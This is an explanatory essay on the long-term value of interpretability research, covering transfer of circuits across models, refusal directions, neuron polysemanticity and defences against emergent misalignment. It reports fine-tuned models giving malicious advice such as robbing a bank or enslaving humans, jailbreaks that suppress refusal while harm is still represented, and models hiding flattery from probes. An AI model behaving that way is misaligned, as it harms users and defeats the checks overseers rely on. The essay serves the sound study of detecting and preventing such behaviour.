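An explanation could become useful later by transferring to future models, by guiding the choice of training intervention, or by helping with detection. Any one of these can fail while another works, as the running example of flattery shows.

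Transfer means that a finding from one model applies to another. If similar groups of attention heads carry the user's doubt in the next generation of models, researchers can go straight to them. The benefit is large if features are as universal as Olah hopes, but close to nothing if every model handles doubt differently.

Guiding a training intervention means using the explanation to decide what to change while the model learns. Google DeepMind's team mentions techniques that suppress an unwanted concept in the activations during fine-tuning, so that the model learns the task another way. The next model doesn't need to have the same heads, because researchers can fit the intervention to each new model. The alternative is to collect better data, which the team calls an extremely strong baseline. Developers would also have to alter their training systems to use these interventions.

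Detection means finding faults in a model's internals that people would miss in its outputs. Researchers could train a new probe for flattery on each new model, so detection can work even when nothing about the old model's mechanism carries over. But the fault must be detectable in the internals when it isn't in the outputs. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that any method will be highly reliable here, but describes interpretability as a useful "de-correlated signal", meaning one that tends to fail in different cases from other methods.

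Success on one route doesn't guarantee success on the others either. Researchers might find the same attention heads carrying doubt in every model and still not know which training examples would change them. A probe might detect that a model flatters without showing how to stop it. Developers might use their knowledge of how flattery arises to improve their training recipe, and their model might still learn to hide its flattery from probes.

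Each of these routes could succeed without the others, but their chances of success are correlated. All of them are less likely to work if the field's explanations are mostly false, and all depend on researchers being able to work with the internals of future models.

### Findings and methods

The payoff might come from a finding or from the method behind it. Genadi and colleagues' finding about attention heads may be obsolete as soon as developers replace the two models in the study, but researchers can run the same search, with probes and then steering, on the replacements.

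Google DeepMind's team argues that most safety-relevant contributions are about method. Researchers work on models far from the systems that worry them, so most of what they learn about a particular model isn't directly useful. Its main value is to show which methods yield understanding in general. The team applies this to a project it supervised on whether a model recognises a named person or thing. In its view, the insight into invented answers mattered less than the evidence that SAEs can turn up something nobody was looking for. The team makes an exception for findings that bear directly on safety, such as the reason a model deceives.

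If DeepMind's team is right, the premise about carrying over to future models becomes easier to believe, since a method can survive changes that would make a particular circuit disappear. But a method is a tool, and the team considers comparison with baselines crucial for tools. Researchers who expect the payoff to come from their method therefore can't dismiss every worse result than a simpler method's, though they can still object that the comparison used the wrong task. Researchers who claim only to have understood a mechanism must instead use their explanation to make predictions that could turn out false.

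Researchers put a great deal of effort into SAEs, partly because they hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for concepts than simpler techniques could. When Anthropic's researchers later wanted to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the best tool was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Working with the model's internals did help with a later problem, but the simpler method worked better than the more elaborate one.

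Some researchers think that asking for results like this distorts the field. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, comparison with black-box baselines favors work that beats them, whether or not it produced any understanding. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes nearly the opposite position and proposes judging research by both the quality of its explanations and what they enable people to do. The researcher Richard Ngo, replying to Charbel-Raphaël's essay, objected to requiring a worked-out use in advance, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Potts similarly lists fields that people once considered irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption.

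Ngo's point is a fair reason to fund some research without a definite use in mind, but it gives little reason to prefer interpretability to other fields. Defenders of any unproductive field could say the same, and Potts's list contains only fields that succeeded. The deferred-payoff argument is more useful than a general appeal to curiosity because its premises are specific enough to be shown false.

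### A worked example

Multiplying the premises together shows how quickly moderate doubts add up. The numbers here are illustrative, and each probability is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose the explanation has a 0.7 chance of being true. If it is true, it has a 0.3 chance of carrying over to a later model or problem, and if it carries over, the simple methods have a 0.4 chance of failing there. Then

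$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.084.$$

If a guaranteed fix today is worth $F$ and the later benefit is worth $B$, the research has the higher expected value when $0.084\,B > F$, so $B$ must be more than about 12 times $F$. The conditions on the probabilities matter because whether an explanation carries over to a model and whether baselines fail on it aren't independent, as close successors and radically different systems show. Estimating the 0.4 over all future models, including those to which the explanation doesn't apply, would probably give too high a figure.

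To see which probability matters most, set each one to 1 in turn:

| Assumption made certain | Chance of a payoff | Later benefit needed, as a multiple of today's fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 12 |
| The explanation is true | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| It carries over | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| The simple methods fail | 0.21 | 4.8 |

The chance of carrying over matters most because it is the lowest and has the most room to rise, but it is also hard to estimate. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the later benefit would have to be 36 times that of today's fix, and if it were 0.6, only 6 times. A researcher who thinks methods carry over twice as often as findings could halve the required benefit by relying on the method instead of the finding. In this example, proof that the explanation is true helps less than evidence that a similar one holds in the next model.

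The calculation leaves out timing. If researchers could get half of the benefit by starting only when the problem appears, the work done now adds only the other half, and the required multiple doubles to 24.

Having several routes helps. Suppose that, given a true explanation, each of the three has the same 0.12 chance of paying off (0.3 times 0.4), and that any one of them would deliver the whole benefit. If their chances were otherwise independent, at least one would succeed with probability

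$$0.7 \times \left(1 - 0.88^3\right) \approx 0.22,$$

and the required multiple would fall to about 4.5. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 12. The truth is presumably somewhere between, since the same difficulties in reading a network would hurt all of them.

Whether a multiple of 12 is demanding depends on the later benefit. It is prohibitive if the benefit is a slightly better cure for flattery, but easy to meet if the benefit is catching a model that is sabotaging its developers. In the second case, Gao's big bet makes sense even at much worse odds. But stakes that large favour every kind of safety research that might prevent the same disaster. Since the benefit is the same for all of them, interpretability has to compete on its chance of success and the resources it needs.

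## Whether findings from one model hold in another

In the worked example, the chance that an explanation carries over to a later model had the largest effect on the result, and the value used for it, 0.3, was only a guess. Experiments that compare models can improve that guess, but researchers use the word "transfer" for several different things.

### Four things that can carry over

Genadi and colleagues proposed that a user's doubt affects Gemma-3's second answer through a group of attention heads. If they are right, researchers studying the next model might reuse a trained tool, a specific finding, a general pattern or a method, and success would mean something different for each of these.

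The trained tool could be a probe on those heads, a steering vector or an SAE. It transfers if, after a quick adjustment at most, it works about as well on the new model as a tool trained there from scratch. Copying it over unchanged doesn't work, because two models' activations are usually lists of different lengths, and the same position in each list means different things.

The specific finding, that these heads carry the doubt, transfers to a new model if the same steps produce flattery there and an intervention confirms it. The heads may be in different layers, and there may be more of them, as long as they do the same job.

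A general pattern is a kind of component that appears in many models. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to output B next. A pattern transfers if researchers find it performing the same function in models that nobody had examined when it was first described.

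A method, such as training probes throughout a model and then steering to see which locations matter, transfers if it produces a tested explanation of the new model with reasonable effort. Methods should transfer most easily, but researchers who bring only a method to the next model start out knowing nothing about what is in it.

### Circuits across training and size

Pythia is a family of open models that share the same design and training text, with 154 copies of each saved at different points in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), following each model across 300 billion tokens, or word pieces, of training text.

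The study used four tasks simple enough for small models. One was the Mary-and-John task from GPT-2 Small. Another required the model to finish a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year. The other two tested whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects and which pronoun it used for a man or a woman named earlier.

For each saved copy, an algorithm estimated how much performance would fall if each connection, taken separately, carried activations from a misleading prompt, such as one where Mary gives the drink and John is the right answer. The team then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

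Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Successor heads favour the next item in a series, such as Friday after Thursday. The main one weakened towards the end of training, while a head six layers later began performing the same function. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

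In the Pythia models, the steps of a computation lasted longer than the heads that carried them out. Some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, a second group passes this on, and the last heads then attend to Mary's name and copy it. Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step's effect ran through the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they did not jump when heads changed roles. A claim like "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" would have become false during the training of a single model, but the description of the steps held across a seventeenfold increase in size.

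Some details did change. The smallest model did not use one type of head that the others used, and larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. GPT-2 Small and Pythia both have heads that lower the probability of words already mentioned. In GPT-2 Small these heads hurt performance on the Mary-and-John task by suppressing the correct name, while in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. Switching them off in Pythia because they hurt GPT-2 Small would therefore have made Pythia worse at the task.

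Induction heads are the clearest case of a finding that holds across models. In most of the Pythia models they appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, which agrees with earlier work that found they appeared between 2 and 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes.

This is good evidence that findings transfer between closely related models. It may be weaker evidence for transfer between successive commercial models, whose developers change the data, the design and the later stages of training all at once. Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and they warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more ways of reaching the answer.

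### An ability that small models lack

Some of the abilities that worry safety researchers may appear only in large models, and then no small model contains a circuit that could transfer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied a harmless case. They worked at Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and examined how it answers multiple-choice questions. To do this a model has to know the answer and also work out which letter goes with it. They scored three sizes of Chinchilla in both ways, by whether the model favoured the right letter and by whether it favoured the text of the right answer:

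| Parameters | Right letter, % | Right text, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 26 | 32 |
| 70 billion | 68 | 65 |

With four options, guessing scores 25%. The middle model, with 7 billion parameters, had some of the knowledge needed but could not turn answers into letters. On artificial questions that needed no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this ability may have appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text. Whatever the reason, researchers could not have found the mechanism that picks the letter by studying the 7-billion-parameter model, however carefully they did so.

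Techniques that others had developed on much smaller models worked well on Chinchilla. The team used them to narrow the final steps of the computation to 45 components, including 32 of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads. When the researchers copied these components' activations from one question into the processing of another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question. The most interesting heads attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it into the answer.

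The explanation of how those heads find the letter held up less well. The team guessed that they look for the Nth item in a list, and tested this by changing the questions. Different punctuation between the options made little difference. When random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the researchers' simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads hardly contributed. The heads therefore rely partly on general information about position in a list and partly on information specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues expect such details to matter when somebody deliberately gives the model odd inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

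The explanation was already incomplete for slightly unusual inputs to the model it came from. When researchers apply an explanation to a new model, it may fail because the new model works differently, because the explanation was never right outside the examples used to build it, or both.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents used against jailbreaks comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in each chat model they tested. They computed it separately for each model, so the pattern and the method carried over between models, but no trained tool did.

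Later work has complicated the claim that only one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in the same model that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for judging a request harmful from the direction for refusing it, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

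*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, for lack of ability and because a request was unclear. The directions differed, and those for safety were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. The paper's explanation, based on SAEs, is that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features shape how each kind is worded.

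The practical result, a direction that turns refusal up or down, has held up better than the explanation the paper's title suggests. A developer who wants a model to refuse more often can use the direction without knowing whether other directions would also work. Zhao's distinction matters a great deal for a detector, though, because one that monitors only the refusal direction would miss a harmful request if a jailbreak kept it from activating that direction.

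### Moving tools between models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to move the trained tools themselves. They gave a smaller and a larger model from the same family the same ordinary web text and learned a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other,

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations for the same word, $P$ is a table of learned weights and $b$ a constant. They learned a map in the opposite direction at the same time, with a penalty if a trip there and back altered the activations.

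As a first check they joined the models. The smaller one processed the text up to some layer, the map converted its activations, and the later layers of the larger model finished the job. The table gives the error in predicting the next word, where lower is better:

| Pair of models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
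| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

Chen, Merullo and colleagues consider the joined models close to the originals and take this as support for a weak form of universality, Olah's idea that the same features recur in different networks. That seems fair for GPT-2. However, the joined Gemma model did clearly worse than the small Gemma alone, and the Gemma pair is the closest to the models people use.

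Probes transferred most easily. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were applied unchanged to the larger model's activations, which had been mapped down to the smaller model. Over eight classification tasks, they were about as accurate on average as probes trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors gave mixed results. Vectors that make one Gemma model answer in another European language were transferred to a second Gemma model. For some languages they worked about as well as vectors made directly in the second model, and for others they hardly worked at all. More common languages tended to do better. Vectors for general formatting instructions transferred less well.

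A sparse autoencoder (SAE) transferred from a smaller model to a larger one was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. This is partly because the transferred features can occupy only as many dimensions as the smaller model has, which leaves the rest of the larger model's activations undescribed. As a starting point for further training, however, the transferred SAE reduced the computation needed to reach high quality by 30 to 50%.

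Transfer also depended on the kind of feature. In GPT-2, features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that track meaning mostly transferred either well or not at all. Chen, Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings while the machinery for grammar stays similar. If that is right, it is bad news for safety researchers, because an intention to deceive is presumably much more like a specific meaning than like a feature of grammar.

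This is still a considerable advance on the experiment in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), which joined GPT-2 medium to a smaller GPT-2 model and produced a better-than-chance classifier of film reviews in only 3 of 11 runs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) goes further in a different setting, with a method for joining parts of separately trained networks across different designs and datasets without a learned map. The method describes each input by its similarity to a set of reference inputs, and these similarities can match in two networks even when their activations look nothing alike. Those networks classify or reconstruct data, so the results show that similar representations form in very different networks, but not that a steering vector would still work when transferred to another model.

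Every map of the kind Chen, Merullo and colleagues used needs activations from both models on the same inputs. *PRISM* (2026), which concerns models that call outside programs, uses the same approach to move intervention directions from a smaller model to its larger sibling. It fits the map on harmless inputs only, which makes sense because a developer may have plenty of harmless text and few examples of the fault. Such a map can save work on a new model, but it can't be used to predict what the model will be like, because the model has to exist before the map can be fitted.

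### Predicting what a model does with unfamiliar inputs

Whether an explanation holds on new inputs is closely related to whether it holds in a new model, and is easier to study. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 very small models to judge whether a string of parentheses is valid. A model could fit all the training examples by checking either that the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones or that they are properly nested. The string ")(" has equal numbers of each but is not properly nested, and the team kept all such strings out of training. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar examples, so ordinary tests could not show which rule it had learned.

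The researchers then looked inside the models as they processed only familiar strings. In some models, an attention head at the end of the string separated the positions where too many parentheses had already closed from the rest. Models with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to strings they had never seen. Attention patterns also predicted which rule a model would apply in models that the team had held back from the analysis.

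The result held in a second setting, where 79 small language models learned to turn English statements into questions. For most simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right question. But for "The dog that can swim will bark", a model has to move "will", not "can". Models with an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary on familiar sentences were much more likely to get the unfamiliar ones right.

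Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads caused the behaviour by forcing every head in the parentheses models to spread its attention evenly. This made models with one variety of the telltale head worse at applying the nesting rule. It made models with the more common variety better at it, because those heads had been interfering. In the English models, the corresponding test had almost no effect. A pattern can therefore be a reliable sign of what a model will do without helping to produce that behaviour.

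This counts against the first premise of the deferred-payoff argument, that the explanation has to be true. A good indicator was enough for prediction, at least in these models. Fixing the behaviour would still require knowing the cause, and strengthening the more common kind of head to improve nesting would have done harm.

Two further results suggest that switching parts off can be a misleading way to test an explanation. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.24). A component can therefore look dispensable on the inputs tested and matter a great deal on others. Some one-layer models also used a crude shortcut on unfamiliar strings, judging them by the first symbol alone, although they never did so on familiar ones. The researchers suspect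 that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it wherever it would have lowered accuracy.

These models are tiny, and the team knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of copies, which nobody can do with a frontier model. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to mean less in larger networks.

### When the first explanation was wrong

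These experiments mostly test whether an accepted explanation holds in other models. In October 2026, a dispute began over whether one of the field's founding explanations had been correct in the first place.

Astral Codex Ten describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers called such neurons polysemantic, and the standard explanation became superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into shared neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity can occur without superposition. For example, a network could have no more features than neurons but arrange them along directions that don't line up with single neurons, and its neurons would still respond to several unrelated features.

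Nick Cammarata, who helped propose the superposition account and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdraws much of that account in his essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. He went back to the cat-and-car images, looked for a single thing they might have in common, and now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which fits his reading.

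He found the same in language models, along with a pattern he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect others, each related to the one before. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", to strings of computer code in web addresses, and to Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they also turned out to be about "pr" words.

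Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters and has promised details in a companion paper.

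The rise from earlier figures is smaller than it looks. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In a review of the essay on his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The closest comparison is on GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The judging is a larger source of uncertainty, because someone determined to find one idea behind a neuron's responses will usually come up with one.

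Research on smaller models has described neurons very differently. In *NeuronScope* (2026), cooperating AI agents split each neuron's responses into separate meanings, and one version of the method found about five per neuron in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron responded both to expressions of cause and to uses of prepositions. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron with one job and four offshoots could come out as five clusters. Model size may also explain some of the difference, since Cammarata believes that larger models have narrower neurons. Gao's substitution test, of which the dobermann and the snail are a small, informal version, could settle which account is better by judging each description by its predictions.

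An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the essay might come to be seen as "a major moment in scientific history". Mowshowitz quotes an observer who said that people outside the field were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, called it fine. Mowshowitz himself thinks that the work is solid but its admirers overstate it, and that it doesn't show interpretability is about to be solved. Nanda told the Hindustan Times that researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee a complete picture. He joked that a neuron for pointed objects might combine with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. His team has the same concern about interpretability in general, and labelling neurons separately doesn't address it, even with a 90% success rate.

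Cammarata's account, if right, is a problem for anyone who relies on findings transferring between models. Neurons with mixed meanings turned up in image models and then in language models of many sizes, so the observation transferred about as well as anything in the field. Each new case made superposition look better established, but neurons that group related meanings would have produced the same results. Finding the same result in another model supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict something different there.

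A wrong explanation that spreads also does more harm than a right one that doesn't. Much of the work on SAEs rested on the belief that single neurons are hopeless to interpret. If that belief was exaggerated, some of the disappointing results with SAEs might come from solving a smaller problem than people thought. SAEs can still be useful whatever makes neurons hard to interpret, and Cammarata's essay is too new to settle the matter.

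In Cammarata's account, neurons in large models mostly have one describable function, and AI tools can write the descriptions. If so, researchers can label each new model afresh instead of relying on old findings to apply. Cammarata argues that the work gets easier as it goes on, because each neuron that people understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. His approach has already gone from an image model to GPT-2 XL and then to Qwen, which is strong evidence that the method can carry over. He suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

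### If future models are unlike today's

One of Nanda's hopes for interpretability was that it would help people predict future systems. His example was the induction head, which forms suddenly during training and so shows that a model can gain an ability quickly. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie replied that interpretability mostly explains things after the fact. He said researchers had learned that the ability appears suddenly by measuring how well models copied random sequences, and that examining the heads only told them what appeared at the same time. He made the same point about grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. People noticed it first and explained it afterwards. He suggested that anyone who wants to know what future systems will do would learn more from reading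 the latest conference papers.

The Pythia results partly support his view. Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes acquire the same abilities after similar amounts of text. They could see this from test scores alone, but looking inside the models suggested that the necessary attention heads form at about the same time in all of them, which may be why larger models learn these tasks no faster.

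Segerie also asked whether anyone knew of cases where interpretability came before the discovery, and there are now a few. Li and colleagues predicted rules that their models had not yet had a chance to reveal. They also cite a 2026 study in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues inspected a language model's attention patterns, worked out a way it should fail, and built an input that acted on it like a visual illusion. These predictions concern new inputs to existing models. None of these studies attempts the harder task of predicting what a model that hasn't been trained yet will do.

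Google DeepMind's team concedes that much of the field's work does not transfer well. It holds projects on toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small and purpose-built model organisms to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not generalise. It advises studying current frontier models as closely as possible, on the grounds that researchers who do so will adapt when the frontier moves. This is a reasonable argument that researchers' skills and methods will carry over, but it leaves much less hope that findings will, since the team expects to learn about the next model largely by studying that model.

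The team had also recommended long-lived topics such as superposition. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that superposition was mostly a misreading. The topic has stayed relevant, but researchers can discuss an explanation for years, across successive model designs, without testing it against competing explanations.

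## Whether an explanation helps choose how to train a model

Even if researchers have to explain each new model from scratch, the explanation can help them decide how to train it. Suppose a chatbot flatters users because certain attention heads carry a signal that the user doubts its answer. Researchers might find and rewrite training conversations that reward this, such as ones where the assistant apologises as soon as somebody objects. Or they might keep the conversations and suppress the signal from those heads during training.

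Rewriting the conversations is a benefit of understanding, because the researchers used the explanation to decide what to change. Suppressing the signal may not be, because it acts directly on the model's internals and can work without any explanation.

An explanation therefore counts as guidance only if developers who lacked it would have chosen a worse intervention. Otherwise it may be true and may even have saved developers time, but the trained model is no better for it. Emergent misalignment is a good test case because, within about 18 months, researchers explained it, built training methods around its internal signature, and found fixes that don't use the model's internals.

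### Bad advice that makes a model malicious

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which argued for enslaving humans. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the code was secure, or when the same kind of insecure code came with an educational purpose.

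*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, produced the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects from health to personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice.

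The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where a grader scores the model's answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training activates something already in the model.

### Finding a character inside the model

To find out what the training had activated, they compared GPT-4o's internals before and after fine-tuning, in four steps:

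1. They trained an SAE on activations from the model's middle layer while it processed ordinary pre-training text. This gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misbehaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
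4. They examined the texts on which each of the ten was most active, to work out what it represented.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Among the models the team examined, the change in this feature alone separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error.

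This suggested an explanation. A model learns many characters from its pre-training text, some of them bad. A bad character makes insecure code or harmful advice more probable, so strengthening it is an easy way for the model to fit new examples of either. But this also makes the character's many other behaviours more probable.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They picked about 30 features per model from those that bad training had shifted most, choosing ones whose labels sounded relevant, such as manipulation or requests to bypass restrictions. A fifth of these features made a well-behaved model misaligned when turned up. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most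 35% for fine-tuning on bad advice in any of the models.

The team also steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same shifted group. At their best settings, these features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the features with relevant labels. The labels were therefore informative about what the features do, but the size of a feature's shift did not correlate with how well it steered.

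This explanation is well supported for a mechanistic one, because interventions in five models gave consistent results. It is still incomplete. Different kinds of bad data produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched any single feature, and Wang and colleagues think a deeper explanation may need to involve circuits.

### What the explanation said about the data

Wang and colleagues then repaired the misaligned GPT-4o by training it further on correct answers, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, which they attributed to one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead, though unrelated to code, brought the rate to 0.5%.

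Nothing in this retraining method depends on the toxic persona feature. The explanation does make the result less surprising, because if fine-tuning only strengthened an existing character, a little good advice on any subject might weaken it again. But anyone who has seen bad behaviour spread from one subject to others could also wonder whether good behaviour does too, and try the same retraining. The fix is effective and needs little data, but it fails the counterfactual test.

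The features were more useful for deciding which data to distrust. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the tests still showed no misalignment. That rise would give a developer a reason to clean the data. But it would not show which examples to remove, and the team had chosen this feature because they already knew it was associated with misalignment.

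Vetter and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of the explanation. If the bad characters come from pre-training text, the features should help developers find that text and filter it out. The companies have not published their models' training data, so the team ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly they activated the features. The top-ranked documents were stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

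Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did have a clear effect, even in models other than the one whose features were used to select the documents. Evidently, subject matter that activates a feature is not enough to bring out the character, and the format or the machine-written phrasing matters too.

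This prediction about data failed, and data is what guidance on training most needs to get right. Filtering could still work, because removing stories from pretraining text is different from adding a few at the end of training. Still, Wang and colleagues had also seen negligible misalignment from many kinds of human-written data, once they excluded incoherent models. The plain description that machine-written bad answers are the dangerous kind seems to predict misalignment better than the features do.

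### Changing activations while the model trains

Other methods use the internal signature directly. In 2025 a group working with Anthropic proposed computing an "evil" persona vector and adding it during training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this method works and tests it against simpler ones.

Researchers have a model answer the same questions twice, once with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to be evil and once with one telling it to be helpful. They keep the questions where both instructions worked, and subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. During fine-tuning they steer the model along this vector, towards the character they want to avoid. With that push in place, the model can already produce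 the bad examples easily, so training needs to change its connections less in that direction. The researchers remove the push after training. They could also use the vector to screen data, by measuring how far each example moves the activations along it.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four harmful datasets and compared the persona vector with several defences. One was a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions. Another mixed in harmless examples equal to 5% of the data. The team chose these either at random or by a score,

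$$s = \frac{L_{\text{bad}} - L_{\text{good}}}{L_{\text{good}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $L_{\text{good}}$ is the average error of an aligned model in predicting an example's answer, $L_{\text{bad}}$ the average error of several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that stops tiny errors from dominating. High-scoring examples are ones that a misaligned model finds much harder to predict. The misaligned models came from other datasets than the one under test. Computing the score needs only the models' predictions, so it is a black-box method. The last defence, inoculation prompting, is a written instruction that the next part explains. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned:

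| Defence during fine-tuning | Insecure code, % | Legal advice, % | Medical advice, % | Security advice, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Penalty for drifting | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Harmless examples, random | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Harmless examples, by score | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |

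The persona vector removed 97% of the misalignment on average, and the scored examples removed 94%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little.

The two defences differ more in their side effects. Reasoning that a precise defence should stop only the spread, the team also checked whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. With the scored examples, it learned that behaviour on all four datasets. With the persona vector, it learned to write insecure code, but it gave bad legal advice 4% of the time instead of 23%.

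In a separate test, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a smaller Qwen model's score from 66% to 91% when no defence was used. With a weak persona vector the score stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that adding well-chosen data is currently the best defence.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the concept out instead of adding it. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, researchers replace the activations $h$ during training with

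$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. The model then has to fit the examples some other way and gains nothing by strengthening the concept. Developers don't need to write or collect any new data, which would matter a great deal in cases where good data is hard to get.

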